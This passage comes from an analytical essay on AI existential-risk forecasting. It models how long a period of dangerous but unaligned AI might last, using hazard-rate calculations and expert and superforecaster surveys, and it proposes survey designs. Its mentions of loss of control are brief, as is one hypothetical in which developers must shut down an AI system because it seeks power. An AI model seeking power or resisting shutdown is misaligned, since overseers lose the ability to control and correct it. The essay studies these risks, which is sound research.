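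The minimum also varies widely among respondents. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the ESPAI question about extinction from AI of any kind, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A respondent who answered 70% and attributes all of that risk to loss of control must think a dangerous period is more likely than not. One who answered 0% need not think so, and may expect alignment to come first or dangerous AI never to come.

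Some critics think these numbers are too unreliable to support any inference. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that, unlike most forecasts policymakers see, they come from no validated model or method and may be guesses. Even if they are guesses, the minimum still describes what a person must believe to be consistent, but it does not show that a dangerous period will happen. The objection weakens the formula for the gap much more, because the formula divides one guess by another.

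### Danger that rises, falls or comes in steps

A constant hazard rate is convenient but hard to believe. More capable systems can do more damage and are harder to contain, while safety research makes each system less dangerous than it would otherwise be. If the rate changes, we can add up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H. The chance of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

Very different histories can have the same total, so even someone who knew H exactly could not work out how long the danger lasted.

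*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models agreements to restrain AI development. It covers a *takeoff*, the climb from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything. It assumes that three-quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the climb. If the danger grows exponentially with capability, the last step of progress is nine times as dangerous as the first.

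We can combine this with the AI Futures Project's example, where the total hazard is −ln(0.25), or about 1.39. If alignment arrived exactly halfway up, the world would have faced only a quarter of that hazard, and the chance of catastrophe would be

1 − exp(−1.39/4) ≈ 29%

instead of 75%. The last few months of a gap could therefore matter far more than the first few, and two gaps of equal length could carry very different risks depending on how capable AI was when they closed.

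Some of the danger may not depend on time at all. Gan distinguishes *state hazard*, which comes from having a dangerous system in the world, from *step hazard*, which comes from training a stronger system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. State hazard grows with every month the system runs. Step hazard depends only on how much capability developers add. If three new generations of AI each carry a 2% risk when developers first train them, the total is

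1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

whether the three arrive within a year or over thirty years. For someone who thinks that most of the danger comes in steps, a risk estimate contains almost no information about the length of the gap.

The difference also affects whether a slowdown helps. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same distinction. A slower takeoff adds state hazard by exposing the world to each system for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the next step. Published forecasts leave the takeoff's length, and so the size of both effects, very uncertain. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, their medians run from 9 to 18 months, far shorter than the decade or two that fits the ESPAI answers about what follows HLMI, but their 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. At a constant yearly hazard rate, a takeoff of 15.5 years would carry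 roughly ten times as much state hazard as one of 18 months, and the same step hazard if nobody learned anything along the way.

Researchers would presumably learn something over time, so the danger could fall. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that each year of alignment research reduces the risk from advanced AI by about one percentage point. At that rate, a 50% risk would take about 50 years to eliminate, which means alignment would be solved around 2072. Few other published figures can be used to calculate an alignment date, but this one is a rough judgement made before AI did much research of its own.

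Falling danger can even make an endless gap survivable. Imagine that the hazard rate starts at 2% a year and halves every five years as people learn to contain systems that they still can't align. The total hazard over all future time is

H = 0.02 × 5 / ln 2 ≈ 0.14

so the chance of catastrophe is about 13%, even though alignment never arrives. At a constant 2%, the same risk would correspond to a gap of only seven years.

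In the main scenario of Gan's model, the strongest system of the takeoff would, without any protection, be about 57 times as dangerous as a safety limit of roughly 1% a month allows. Safety researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times to reach the limit, since 2^5.8 is about 57. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so reaching the limit would take about 17 months. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take nearly three years. Gan fitted the assumed productivity to the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

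### Warnings, and methods that developers don't use

People may also react to what happens during the gap. Suppose a ten-year gap starts with a hazard rate of 1% a year. After three years, an AI system causes a serious accident, and governments respond with rules that cut the rate to 0.2%. The total hazard is 3 × 1% + 7 × 0.2% = 4.4%, less than half the 10% it would have been if the rate had stayed at 1%. An analyst who saw only the resulting 4.3% risk and assumed a constant rate of 1% would conclude that the gap lasted a little over four years.

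Forecasters do expect smaller disasters. In LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. They most often pictured AI introducing errors into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Some panelists thought such events would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

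A warning can also raise estimates of extinction risk if the response is weak. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a future in which AI kills more than a million people without anyone intending it, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the danger. Seven superforecasters gave this a 6% chance by 2050. On average, they said it would make extinction 23 times as likely, although one person's strong opinion accounts for much of that. The experts considered a milder warning, in which developers have to shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power, and gave it a 54% chance by 2050. If it never came, they would cut their estimate of extinction risk by about 40%.

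After the alignment date, some danger remains for as long as some developers don't use alignment methods. If the gap lasts two years at 1% a year, and a few careless companies then keep the rate at 0.1% for thirty years, the total hazard is 2% + 3% = 5%. More than half of that comes after alignment is solved. Putting all 5% into the formula with a 1% rate would give a gap of five years rather than two.

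*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much experts think the risks depend on what people do. The 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years. If things continued as usual, they put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. If society adopted pragmatic safety measures, only five stayed above 10%, including AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, which is far short of extinction, and many of the risks have little to do with alignment. But the estimates still show that the experts did not assume people would take every useful precaution by default.

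### Slow and rapid progress on the LEAP panel

LEAP comes closer than the older surveys to linking risk with time, because it asked about catastrophe, defined much as in the tournament, by several dates and under different assumptions about progress. The figures without an assumption come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). These are the experts' medians:

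| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures don't give a hazard rate for the gap, because two people who make no assumption about progress could give nearly the same answers while expecting gaps of very different lengths. Suppose one expects a gap of a single year, with a 5% risk, that is equally likely to fall in any year from 2027 to 2100. The other expects AI to be dangerous in all 74 of those years, at 0.07% a year, so the gap would last at least 74 years. Both would answer about 0.3% by 2030, 1.6% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which is close to the median expert's answers.

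The rapid scenario is more informative because it removes most of the uncertainty about when AI becomes dangerous. In that scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, so dangerous AI has almost certainly arrived by then. Yet half of the 10% risk falls after 2050. Someone who gave exactly these answers must think that AI could still cause a catastrophe more than twenty years after it became dangerous. This would mean a long gap if they expect alignment to remain unsolved for that long, but not if they expect some developers to ignore a known solution or are worried mostly about misuse.

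The experts put the risk by 2100 five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that this was partly because faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This is some evidence that experts think more time would lower the risk, and alignment research also takes time.

But the scenarios differ in much more than speed, so the fivefold difference doesn't measure the effect of lost time. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it also compresses years of research into days or weeks and independently finds new cures for cancer, according to *Introducing LEAP*. A system like that is more dangerous than an assistant no matter how long it took to build. It also arrives earlier, which leaves more years before 2100 in which it could do harm. Experts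 could have given the same answers even if they expected a five-year gap in both scenarios, as long as they thought dangerous AI would probably not arrive this century in the slow one.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that conditional forecasts often fail to answer the causal question people care about. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid may also infer that companies were racing, that governments stayed out of the way, and that safety teams had little influence. Each of these would raise the risk, but slowing AI down would not necessarily change them. To isolate the effect of speed, a survey would have to describe the same AI system arriving in 2030 or in 2040, with the same companies and laws.

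The institute's summary of the survey gives the slow and rapid catastrophe forecasts for experts only. We can't infer the superforecasters' forecasts from their higher estimate for smaller disasters, since someone can expect many accidents and still think it nearly impossible for AI to kill a tenth of humanity. So we can't tell whether the old disagreement about catastrophe has narrowed along with the disagreement about dates.

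The institute also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the experts' estimates. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach the high end of its own forecast, its estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This comparison has the same weakness as the one using human forecasts, because more capable AI is both more dangerous and a sign of faster progress.

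### Questions that would reveal the gap

To learn what people think about the gap, a survey would have to ask each respondent when they expect both dangerous AI and aligned AI, specify a test for whether each has arrived, and then ask about the yearly risk between the two dates.

For the capability date, the survey could copy the format of LEAP's AGI question, which a panel settles, but describe something like a system that could shut down a national power grid despite ordinary defences. The panel should name the first year in which a developer could have built such a system, even if nobody did.

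A test for the alignment date is harder to design, but McCaslin and colleagues list a promising starting point. One expert they interviewed wanted to know how the heads of safety teams at four organisations would answer this question in 2030: if developers immediately trained HLMI with existing methods, how likely would it be to cause extinction within 20 years? Asking this every year would show whether the danger is falling. The alignment date could be the first year the median answer drops below 1%, provided it stays there through the next two generations of AI. That condition would catch methods that work on today's systems but fail on stronger ones. Safety leaders could still be wrong, and some have an interest in sounding confident, so the panel should include outsiders who can inspect the systems.

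With the two tests in place, respondents could say when they expect alignment for different arrival dates of dangerous AI. Here is an imaginary respondent who gives a 60% chance to dangerous AI arriving around 2030 and 40% to around 2045:

| Alignment arrives | If dangerous AI comes in 2030 | If it comes in 2045 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before dangerous AI | 5% | 35% | 17% |
| 0–2 years after | 15% | 20% | 17% |
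| 2–10 years after | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| 10–30 years after | 20% | 10% | 16% |
| Later or never | 30% | 15% | 24% |

Each combined figure is 60% of the 2030 column plus 40% of the 2045 column. This respondent gives an 83% chance of a gap and a 40% chance of one longer than ten years. Their median gap is between two and ten years. The table also shows how the two dates depend on each other, which separate questions about each date would not show.

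Survey designers should ask at least two questions about the yearly risk, because it may change during the gap. Respondents could estimate the chance of catastrophe in the first year, and again in the tenth year if no catastrophe has happened by then. They should also estimate the yearly risk after the alignment date, when the methods exist but some developers may not use them. Otherwise a person who worries mainly about careless companies will look like someone who expects a long gap.

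The survey could then check each person's answers against one another. Suppose the imaginary respondent puts the risk at a constant 1% a year, and we treat the four possible gaps as lasting 1, 6, 20 and 50 years. The chance of catastrophe during the gap is

17% × 1.0% + 26% × 5.8% + 16% × 18.1% + 24% × 39.3% ≈ 14%

If this person had earlier put the total risk at 5%, they would have to revise either that figure or the estimates behind the 14%. About two-thirds of the 14% comes from the "later or never" row, so they might first reconsider whether that outcome really has a 24% chance, or whether the danger would stay at 1% a year for half a century.

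AI forecasters could answer such a long questionnaire cheaply and often, and they now match or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. But according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions, which make up almost all of the joint table. The models may also be less independent of one another than they seem. When researchers put the ESPAI's extinction question to 241 models, the answers varied only a fifth as much as the human ones, so asking a hundred models might add little to asking one.
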